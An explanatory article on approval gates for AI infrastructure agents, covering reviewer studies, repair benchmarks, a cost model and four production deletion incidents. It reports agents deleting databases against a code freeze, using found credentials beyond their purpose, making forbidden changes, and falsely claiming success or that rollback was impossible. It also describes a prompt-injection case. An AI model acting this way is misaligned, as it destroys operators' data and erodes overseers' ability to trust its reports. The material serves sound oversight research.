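If people tire of requests, sending fewer might help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested two ways of doing this. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 went beyond what the user had asked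 for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

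| Design | Participants | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Time spent on requests and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Model filters the requests | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| User writes rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

The filtering model let eight actions through without asking, all of them necessary, and passed all seven unrequested ones to the participant, so a person approved every unrequested action that went ahead in that group. Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter, but the average participant finished the whole study in about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for approval fatigue to set in.

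The participants who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of participants who decided on each action individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the filtering model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rule writers had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133. Yan's data don't show why this group approved so many. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that the screening was already done.

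Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. A higher blocking rate therefore does not necessarily mean less harm. But the rule-writers also approved the deletion of the timesheet more often, 59% of the time compared with 35% for those asked to approve each action. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a team cannot judge its approval step by asking engineers whether they feel in control.

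A team that sets an infrastructure agent's deletions to "ask" leaves each decision to whoever is on call. If the team already knows the answer would be no, it can set a "never" rule in advance. In Yan's experiment, every attempt to read private information was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping any necessary action, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

### What the reviewer sees

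Yan showed every group the same description of each action, but Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues varied what reviewers saw (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains prohibited data.

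Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The first interface, a conventional prompt, showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the call. The third, a chronological log, also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier step. The fourth, an organised summary, contained the same facts as the log but put the instructions first and combined the relevant steps into a statement of what the action would do.

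| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Organised summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving reviewers more information, even unorganised, accounted for nearly three quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals. The benefit of organising it into a summary is less certain. After adjustment, reviewers did 7.9 percentage points better with the summary than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. They also decided faster with the summary. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 requests with the log and seven of 30 with the summary. That is a concern for infrastructure repairs, which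 often have several steps.

More information also made reviewers refuse more legitimate requests. The number of good requests refused for each bad one stopped depends heavily on the share of requests that are bad, and half is far more than any infrastructure team should see. Suppose that 10 requests in every 1,000 are bad and the rates in the table still hold. With the conventional prompt, reviewers would approve five or six of the bad requests and refuse about 80 good ones. With the organised summary, they would approve two or three bad requests and refuse about 140 good ones. Reviewers using the summary would therefore stop three more bad requests and refuse about 60 more good ones. The rates would probably shift, since reviewers who seldom meet a bad request come to expect good ones, and they might then refuse fewer good requests and miss more bad ones.

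Hossain and colleagues also had software enforce the user's instructions with no reviewer present. It blocked any action that broke them and any action it lacked the records to check. In 120 malicious runs with each of two small language models, this cut the number that ended in a forbidden effect from 52 to six for one model and from 58 to seven for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When a team can state a restriction precisely, it seems better to have software enforce it and leave the reviewer only the cases the software cannot check.

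### Evidence from earlier automation

Researchers studied people supervising automation in cockpits and control rooms long before language models. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. As automation took over more of a task, workload fell and routine performance improved, but operators understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

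Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. People seemed most likely to lose track of what a system was doing when automation selected the action as well as analysing information. An infrastructure agent does this when it proposes a repair as well as a cause, whether or not it can carry the repair out. On this evidence, a propose-only design would not protect engineers from losing track of the system.

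Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such findings carry over to professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students, and those four showed no consistent trade-off. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, more automation made no significant difference to routine performance or workload, and it improved the operators' awareness of the situation. However, Jamieson and Skraaning list no result for the operators' performance after the automation failed, which is where the meta-analysis found the harm.

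The failures in the meta-analysis also differ from a bad proposal because the automation broke down and the operator had to do the job by hand. An agent that misdiagnoses a fault keeps working and proposes a plausible repair, so the engineer first has to notice that something is wrong. Noticing this takes knowledge of the system, which an engineer may lose after months of approving repairs without investigating the faults themselves.

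### What an infrastructure approval request should show

These results suggest what to put in front of the engineer. For the checkout failure, a request might look like this:

```
Call         kubectl set resources deployment/checkout -n shop
             --limits=memory=1Gi
Target       cluster prod-eu, service checkout, 20 pods, takes all orders
Difference   memory limit 512Mi -> 1Gi; no other setting changes
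Side effect  Kubernetes replaces all 20 pods, a few at a time
Evidence     20 of 20 pods killed for lack of memory since 18:05 [log]
             this afternoon's release lowered the limit from 1Gi [commit]
Not checked  whether the machines have another 10 GB of memory to spare
Undo         set the limit back to 512Mi; this replaces the pods again
Limits       "No database changes until the sale ends" (incident lead)
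```

The call line shows the stored call that will run, with every argument. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who saw the exact arguments approved fewer unsafe requests than those who saw only a description.

An approval request should identify the target's name, its environment, its owner where there is one, and what depends on it. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else. A reviewer who saw only the job's name could easily have approved the deletion.

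The difference line comes from a dry run and shows the engineer what would change, which may not be clear from the command alone. Zhong and colleagues went beyond a preview with a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents saw the effects and undid them. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so the agents left them for the user to accept or reject. For a call to a cloud provider, engineers have only the preview. In the checkout case, it would show the new memory limit but not that Kubernetes will replace every pod, so the side effect has its own line.

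Evidence should link to the original log entries and measurements so that the engineer can check a claim without searching for them. Human reviewers usually read the agent's explanations first, whereas Anthropic's automated reviewer never sees them. Hossain and colleagues base their summary only on what a separate recorder observed, not on the agent's account, but they warn that a confident, incorrect summary could still make reviewers too trusting. They have not yet tested whether it does.

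Approval requests should make missing evidence just as visible. When Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine after finishing only three of its five safety checks, no person was reviewing the action. A request with the line "2 of 5 checks did not finish" would have given a reviewer an obvious reason to refuse.

The undo line should show what reversing the change would not repair. The new memory limit can be reversed, but doing so replaces the pods a second time and can interrupt orders in progress. For a deletion, the line might show that the last backup is two hours old. The final line repeats any restriction in the words of the person who set it, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, so the engineer does not have to remember it during an outage.

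Engineers who receive 50 requests this long each day will start to skim them, so the full version makes most sense for changes that are hard to undo.

### Testing reviewers on infrastructure changes

None of the approval experiments tested operations engineers in charge of a live service. Yan excluded software workers, Hossain and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, and Anthropic's testers worked in an environment built for the study. On-call engineers know their systems better and have more to lose, but they may also be tired, rushed and inclined to trust an agent that has been right for weeks, so it is unclear whether they would catch more bad changes or fewer.

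The task also differs. Participants in the two experiments could compare each action with the user's request, but during an outage nobody has written down the right repair. An engineer who sees a proposal to restart the checkout service has to know, without being told, that another restart will not help.

Even people with time to think often disagree about which actions are dangerous. In Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The paper also examines fatigue, using a mathematical model of attention rather than an experiment on people.

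*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) comes closest to filling the gap. The study followed eight on-call engineers at AWS through 232 tickets over 17 weeks. An agent read each new ticket and posted an assessment based on the team's runbooks, typically within about 36 seconds. In the second half, another agent compared that assessment with how the engineers had resolved the ticket, then suggested edits to the runbooks. The engineers made all the decisions.

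In the first phase, the average time to resolve an automated alert fell from 12.9 days in the third week to less than a day in the eighth. It rose again in the second phase, to 8.8 days in one week, and the study had no comparison group, so the agent's effect is unclear. D'Antonio and Xie also did not measure whether the engineers followed wrong advice or accepted bad edits, which matters more for approval gates.

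A team can measure how well its own reviewers catch bad changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting materially wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect, even if the reviewer approves. For the online shop, a planted proposal might raise the memory limit of the wrong service, or lower the checkout limit instead of raising it. It is safest to do this in drills, because a false proposal during a real outage would waste time engineers need. One planted proposal a week would produce about 50 results in a year, enough to estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about 14 percentage points.

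## How often agents' repairs fail and when approval is worth the delay

An approval gate prevents harm only when the agent's proposed change is bad, and otherwise the time spent waiting is wasted. Most of the evidence on how often agents get repairs wrong comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a common scoring method.

### Repairs on live applications

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 repair tasks in running applications. Thirteen tasks use a workplace chat service modelled on Slack, six use the business software ERPNext, and one uses the online-shop software Saleor. Each trial starts a fresh Kubernetes cluster, plants one or more faults and keeps simulated traffic flowing. The agent has an hour, can read metrics and logs, and acts within a limited set of permissions without anyone approving its actions.

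Two sets of checks then score the repair. The outcome checks measure errors, response times and completed requests for three minutes after the agent stops. The safety checks restart the affected service or trigger the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. They also test whether the agent made only changes the task permits and left protected data intact. Of the 3,000 trials that Fu and colleagues reported in October 2026, 1,139 (38%) passed both sets. Another 1,236 passed one set and failed the other, so a benchmark with only one set would have produced a higher pass rate.

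The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of its trials. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, moving from the lowest setting to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost per trial.

Fu and colleagues sorted 1,948 failures by cause, slightly more than the 1,861 that their pass counts imply. Some failures appear in more than one row.

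| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The fault, or damage it had caused, was still there | 809 | 42% |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger | 782 | 40% |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal limits | 756 | 39% |
| The agent changed something the task did not permit | 448 | 23% |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 | 16% |

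The 448 failures in which the agent made a forbidden change matter most for an approval gate. In 261 of them, the agent changed a subsystem other than the faulty one. In 57 it changed the right setting by too much, and in 51 it altered protected settings on a database server. Some of these changes may have been harmless, but an engineer would probably want to see them before the agent applied them.

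The models differed widely on this measure. The last column below is calculated from the published failure shares and excludes trials in which the agent never declared it had finished.

| Model | Trials passed, all settings | Trials that failed with a forbidden change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 6% |
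| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | 21% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 23% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | 16% |

The pass rates are uncertain because they come from only 20 tasks (the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%). But a team choosing by pass rate alone would pick Claude Fable 5.1 over GPT-5.6 Sol and get about twice as many forbidden changes.

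Many of the other failures were omissions, which approval is poorly suited to catching. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials, and in 549 of those they declared the job complete. An engineer asked to approve the partial repair would have seen a correct change and been right to approve it.

Approval might help more with agents that keep making changes after the repair is complete. In 1,638 trials the agent made every change in the reference solution, but 41% of these trials failed. In some, the agent declared success before the system had recovered. In others it spoiled its own repair, for example by setting a connection limit correctly and then raising it past its safe maximum. Agents that changed nothing more after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made further changes. Harder tasks may explain part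 of that difference, but under approve-then-execute each extra change would have needed a new approval.

An agent's own report of success is also weak evidence that a repair worked. Fu and colleagues built a variant of one task in which a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved because one of its test writes had succeeded before the fault returned.

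### A correct diagnosis with the wrong repair

An engineer may approve an agent's repair because its diagnosis is convincing. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is safe. They recorded 302 planted faults in a demonstration shop, gave models the logs, events and measurements, and asked for the cause and a repair. The repair had to name one of seven operations and a target, and it counted as valid only if it suited the incident.

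The results, published in July 2026, cover models from five families. With retrieved reference material, the models named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. Even when they identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, they often chose an invalid repair: 39.5% of the time for GLM, 43.5% for DeepSeek, 47.8% for Kimi, 50.0% for Qwen and 62.0% for MiniMax. Without the retrieved material, these rates ranged from 59.1% to 75.3%.

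One of the fault types, a service running short of memory, closely resembles the checkout failure. For this fault, the models identified the right service at least 97% of the time but proposed a valid repair only 29% to 65% of the time. An engineer should therefore check the repair separately, even when the explanation of the fault is good.

An invalid repair isn't necessarily harmful, though. None of the five models produced a valid repair for any of the 96 faults in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Qwen's plans often left out which dependency to repair, which would probably leave the fault in place without breaking anything else. The scoring is also strict. A fixed rule that was given the correct diagnosis and picked a standard repair was wrong 40.1% of the time, about as often as the best model. The validity labels are still informative, because when Qi and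 colleagues ran Qwen's plans on a live cluster, all 146 valid ones restored the service.

Database repairs show a similar gap between fixing a fault and fixing it safely. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automated systems, including two agents built on GPT-5.5, on 106 faults in running PostgreSQL databases. In the July 2026 results, these systems diagnosed the fault in 32.7% of runs, repaired it in 19.6%, and repaired it within the safety limits in 12.4%. The best system repaired faults safely 17.9% of the time, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators.

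That is a strong reason to let administrators decide on database repairs, at least with models of that generation. It is weaker evidence for approval gates, because the administrators investigated the faults and wrote the repairs themselves. At an approval gate, they would have to spot the flaw in a plausible repair that an agent had written.

### Vague instructions

Agents also make unwanted changes when an unclear request makes them guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 routine operations tasks, such as restarting a service or silencing an alert, each phrased in 32 ways, from fully specified to very vague. The agents worked without approval and used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, all fairly small or old models when the results appeared in July 2026.

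These agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination of model and coding tool. Among runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. In the other runs, the agent took no action, often because it stopped to ask a question. Fu and colleagues incorrectly cite the higher range as a share of all runs.

The most important detail in a request was the target. When the instruction named exactly what to change, 67.9% of the agents' actions did what the user wanted and nothing more. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%. Telling the agents that a mistake would affect a shared or production system barely changed how often they acted (64.0% of runs, compared with 65.5% without the warning). A team can't assume that an agent will be more cautious when the stakes are higher, so the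 gate itself has to account for the blast radius.

An alert normally names the affected service, so an agent that starts from an alert has less to guess than one that starts from an engineer's vague request, such as "clean up the old pods."

### From failure rates to the chance of harm

Benchmark scores depend heavily on how the test is set up. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *SRE-Marathon* that agents have repaired up to 78.5% of faults on a benchmark that injects one at a time. In September 2026 they published a harsher test with about 60 overlapping faults in an hour. Most faults lasted only a few minutes, and the agents could act only once every two minutes. None of the ten methods tested, nine of which ran on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. With one method, customers saw 50% more slow or failed requests than with no intervention. Neither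 test resembles an ordinary week in production.

The tasks are also not a fair sample of a company's incidents. Fu and colleagues aimed theirs at known weaknesses of leading models, which would make agents look worse than they are in everyday work. But real systems may be harder in other ways, because they have undocumented dependencies and colleagues making changes at the same time. Results also go out of date quickly, as the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 shows. Because a test system has no customers, a benchmark that counts bad changes can't measure the harm they would do. Nobody has yet published a production trial that compares agents with and without an approval gate.

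The decision to require approval should depend more on how likely a change is to do harm than on how likely it is to fail, and harm seems to be much less likely. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and coding tool on 12 tasks. The repairs passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and only 38.9% of those on whether the agent had cleaned up after itself. Yet a language model that audited the 16,511 recorded commands flagged only 27 as risky. Those 27 came from at most about 4% of the roughly 650 attempts.

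The 4% is close to the rate of forbidden changes for GPT-6 Astra in *Incident-Arena*, although neither figure measures harm directly, because a permitted command may do a lot of damage and a flagged one may do none. For a strong model, 5% is a reasonable starting estimate, provided the team replaces it with its own data as soon as it can.

### The break-even wait

A team can compare the harm that approval prevents with the cost of waiting for it. Let

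- *p* be the chance that a proposed change is harmful
- *c* the share of harmful changes that reviewers stop
- *H* the cost of the harm, in dollars
- *D* the delay that approval adds, in minutes
- *k* the cost of the outage per minute.

Approval pays when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *k* × *D*

The left side is the average harm that approval prevents, and the right side is the harm from the extra minutes of outage. Dividing both sides by *k* gives the longest wait worth accepting, *pcH*/*k*.

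Suppose that failed orders cost the online shop $500 a minute, that 5% of the agent's changes would do $200,000 of damage, and that reviewers stop half of those. Approval then prevents an average of 5% × 50% × $200,000 = $5,000 of harm per change, which is worth a wait of up to 10 minutes. If the engineer is at a desk and answers in three minutes, the wait costs $1,500 and the shop comes out $3,500 ahead. If the engineer is asleep and takes 20 minutes, the shop loses $10,000 to prevent $5,000 of harm. The table shows how the result changes when one of these illustrative values changes.

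| Value changed | Break-even wait |
|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes |
| Chance of harm (*p*) 1% | 2 minutes |
| Chance of harm (*p*) 15% | 30 minutes |
| Share stopped (*c*) 5% | 1 minute |
| Share stopped (*c*) 75% | 15 minutes |
| Harm (*H*) $2,000 | 6 seconds |
| Harm (*H*) $20 million | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Outage cost (*k*) $50 a minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Outage cost (*k*) $5,000 a minute | 1 minute |

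The two values for *c* are close to the lowest and highest catch rates in the experiments on reviewers, so uncertainty about the catch rate is enough to change the answer from one minute to 15. A higher outage cost weakens the case for approval because it makes each minute of waiting more expensive. When nothing is broken, as in a planned upgrade, *k* is close to zero and approval costs little more than the engineer's time.

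The delay also depends on how the team requests approval. If the engineer approves a repair's three changes separately, each wait can last only 3 minutes 20 seconds, because the three approvals together prevent the same $5,000 of harm as a single approval would. Approving the changes together avoids dividing the allowable wait. The agent can also work while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that sends a person a question and keeps looking for the answer itself until the person is free. An infrastructure agent could likewise request approval as soon as it has a plausible repair and keep testing its diagnosis in the meantime.

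*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule for the share of an agent's actions that people should review. In the simplest case, they should review every action if the expected harm of leaving one unreviewed exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. But when an error can spread through later unreviewed actions, the harm per action rises with the share left unreviewed. In one example, the expected harm is a third of the review cost, but people should still review about a fifth of the actions.

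### The cost of rejecting good repairs

Reviewers also reject some repairs that would have worked, and the outage then continues until the agent or an engineer comes up with another. If *f* is the share of good repairs that reviewers reject and *M* is the number of minutes each rejection costs, approval pays when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *k* × [*D* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*]

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the organised summary refused about 14% of legitimate requests. If each wrong refusal prolongs the checkout failure by 15 minutes, refusals add an average of 0.95 × 0.14 × 15, or about two minutes, and the break-even wait falls from 10 minutes to eight. If each wrong refusal prolongs the failure by an hour, the break-even wait falls to two minutes.

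Wrong rejections matter more as agents improve. If the chance of harm is 1% and each wrong rejection wastes 15 minutes, wrong rejections cost slightly more than approval saves, so requiring approval would lose money even if the engineer answered instantly.

### Why irreversible harm dominates

The cost of the harm has no upper limit, whereas the chance of harm and the share that reviewers stop can't exceed 100%. In the shop's example, perfect reviewers would only double the break-even wait. A bad restart might cost the shop $2,000, while permanently losing its orders database might cost $20 million. If a restart goes wrong one time in ten, it justifies a wait of 12 seconds. If a deletion destroys the database one time in a thousand, it justifies a wait of 20 minutes.

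For a change that engineers can undo, the price of the outage may not matter at all. Suppose a bad change does nothing worse than prolong the same outage for *R* minutes, until someone notices and reverses it. The harm is then *k* × *R*, the outage cost cancels out, and approval pays only when

*p* × *c* × *R* > *D*

With the same 5% and 50%, and 20 minutes to reverse the change, the break-even wait is 30 seconds, whether the shop loses $50 or $50,000 a minute. Few engineers can read a request that fast. If the bad change takes down the whole shop, costing ten times as much per minute, the break-even wait is only five minutes.

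An irreversible change has no *R*, because nobody can end the harm by reversing it. Backups can make some of these changes reversible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested scripted mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Restoring a minimal backup, set up with tools the vendors document, recovered all the protected rows the mistakes had destroyed. If a backup like this cuts the shop's likely loss from $200,000 to $10,000, the break-even wait falls from 10 minutes to 30 seconds.

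The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Kaya and colleagues also gave database tasks to agents running on small open models, and kept a copy of the orders table next to the original. In more than half of the trials that lost protected data, the agents had destroyed only that copy. Restoring a backup also doesn't undo everything. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes was still there after the restore.

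The calculation can overstate the value of approval if reviewers stop the obvious mistakes and miss the most damaging ones. For example, a reviewer may reject a command to delete the orders database but approve a change that replaces the database as a side effect, because that change looks routine. For irreversible changes, a team should therefore use the catch rate for those changes alone, which is probably hard to measure because they are rare. A team can also write a rule that blocks a change outright, which requires no such estimate and adds no wait.

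## What production incidents show about missing and failed gates

In four well-documented incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an AI agent deleted a production database or an entire running environment. Requiring approval makes the most sense for changes like these, but according to the published accounts, no one checked exactly what would be deleted before the agent acted. The agents were coding tools, not products built to respond to alerts, but each could access credentials for live infrastructure.

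Gating failed in three ways. Replit had no gate on the live database. AWS and PocketOS each had a safeguard, but the agent's credentials let it bypass that safeguard. At DataTalks.Club, the owner read what the agent was about to do and let it continue.

### No gate: Replit

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent ran commands that deleted the app's live data. It did so after some of its database queries came back empty. According to SaaStr, the deleted data included 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

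Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and Replit had no setting to enforce it. The app also used one database for development and live data, so the agent needed write access to the live data for its ordinary work. SaaStr admits it had never considered that development and live data might share a database.

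The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while Kaya and colleagues credit Replit's rollback function. In their trials with small open models, at least 20% of those that caused damage ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before reporting. At least 4% of the reports agents wrote missed or denied the change. After a loss, checking with the platform what can be recovered is safer than relying on the agent's answer.

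Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post quoted by NDTV, and the company began separating development databases from production ones. As of December 2026, Replit does not let the agent modify a production database, and the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

Replit's agent can still change the structure of the development database, and publishing the app applies those changes to production. Replit flags any changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. For production data, this is now close to a propose-only design, and its weak point is the person who presses Publish. For example, if that person doesn't confirm that a column was only renamed, Replit drops the column's data.

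### Gates bypassed through credentials: AWS Cost Explorer and PocketOS

In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the incident based on four people familiar with the matter, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that these engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

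Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The event affected one service in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It denies the newspaper's report of a second incident affecting AWS.

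The two accounts disagree more about blame than about events. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, but it has not denied in its published statements that Kiro deleted the environment. Both explanations could be true, since Kiro may have decided to delete the environment and an overly broad role may have allowed it to. Neither account mentions what fault Kiro was trying to fix or whether it showed the engineer an approval request, so a person may also have approved the deletion. AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access, which is sensible under either account.

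PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their bookings. In April 2026, its agent, the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to delete the production volume with a single call.

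When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the mistake is plausible. Kaya and colleagues tested agents on Valkey, a data store where every connection starts in database 0, and put the production data in that database. In 23 of the 57 trials in which protected data was permanently lost, a command meant for staging emptied production instead.

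*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own statement, written by Abdelwahab, reports that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. The agent used the API, so the safeguard on the route people usually took did not apply.

Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available, though he conceded that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists work only in one workspace, project or environment, but he does not describe one limited to managing domains, so a token for managing the production app's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

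Recovery was slow because Railway stored the volume's backups with the volume. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually restored everything, and Abdelwahab says it keeps off-site copies of all customers' data in case of disaster. Railway now also delays deletions made through the API by 48 hours, and it delays deleting the backups too.

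Kaya and colleagues measured how often agents use a credential they come across. They gave agents limited permissions and left an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. The agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a command. But one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw it. Larger models may behave differently, but a team applying least privilege should still count every credential the agent can read as part of its access.

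### A gate that a person waved through: DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev described the deletion of the DataTalks.Club course platform, which he runs, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his newsletter, alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. The agent advised keeping that site's infrastructure separate, but he added it to the platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

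Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent, and told it to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his Terraform folder, including the old state file, to the new computer. He didn't notice the agent unpack this archive and replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.

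The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy" because removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this was logical and did not stop the agent. The command destroyed the network, the load balancers, and the database along with its automated snapshots.

Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips the confirmation. He could object only to a description of the command, and that description didn't mention the database. Earlier that evening, he had caught the mistaken rebuild by seeing the resources themselves. Terraform's check for stale plans would not have caught the deletion, because the agent had replaced the state file before it ran the command.

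AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he reviews each plan and runs it himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform. Each night a script restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.

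People can also act on bad advice from an agent that makes no changes itself. In March 2026, Amazon disclosed that one outage in its retail business involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer served as the gate in this case and did not catch the error. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites press reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference to AI was removed before a staff meeting to discuss it.

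### The four deletions compared

| | Replit, July 2025 | AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's task | Build an app, with a code freeze in force | Make certain changes; details not public | Move another website, then delete duplicate resources | Routine work in staging |
| Credentials | Write access to the app's only database | The engineer's permissions, broader than expected | Enough AWS access to destroy everything in the state file | Account-wide token found in an unrelated file |
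| Gate | None, only written instructions | Second approver, not required in this case | Terraform's confirmation, switched off | 48-hour delay in the dashboard but not in the API |
| Did a person approve? | No | Engineers let Kiro make changes; unclear whether anyone approved the deletion | The owner read the agent's intention and did not object | No |
| Recovery | Fairly easy, despite the agent's false claim | 13 hours according to the Financial Times; "brief" according to Amazon | 24 hours, from a snapshot that only AWS could see | More than 30 hours, from the provider's disaster backup |
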